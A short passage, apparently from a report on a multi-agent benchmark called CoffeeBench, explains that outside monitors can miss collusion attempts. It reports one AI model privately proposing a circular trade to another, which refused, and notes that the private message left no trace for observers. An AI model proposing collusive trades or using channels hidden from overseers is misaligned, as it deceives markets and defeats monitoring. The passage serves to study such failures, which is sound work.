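An outsider can also miss drift when an honest partner refuses to take part in it. On the first day of one CoffeeBench run, GPT-6 Astra proposed a circular trade to Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Sonnet refused. An outsider would have missed the attempt because no trade took place and only the two roasters could read the message.
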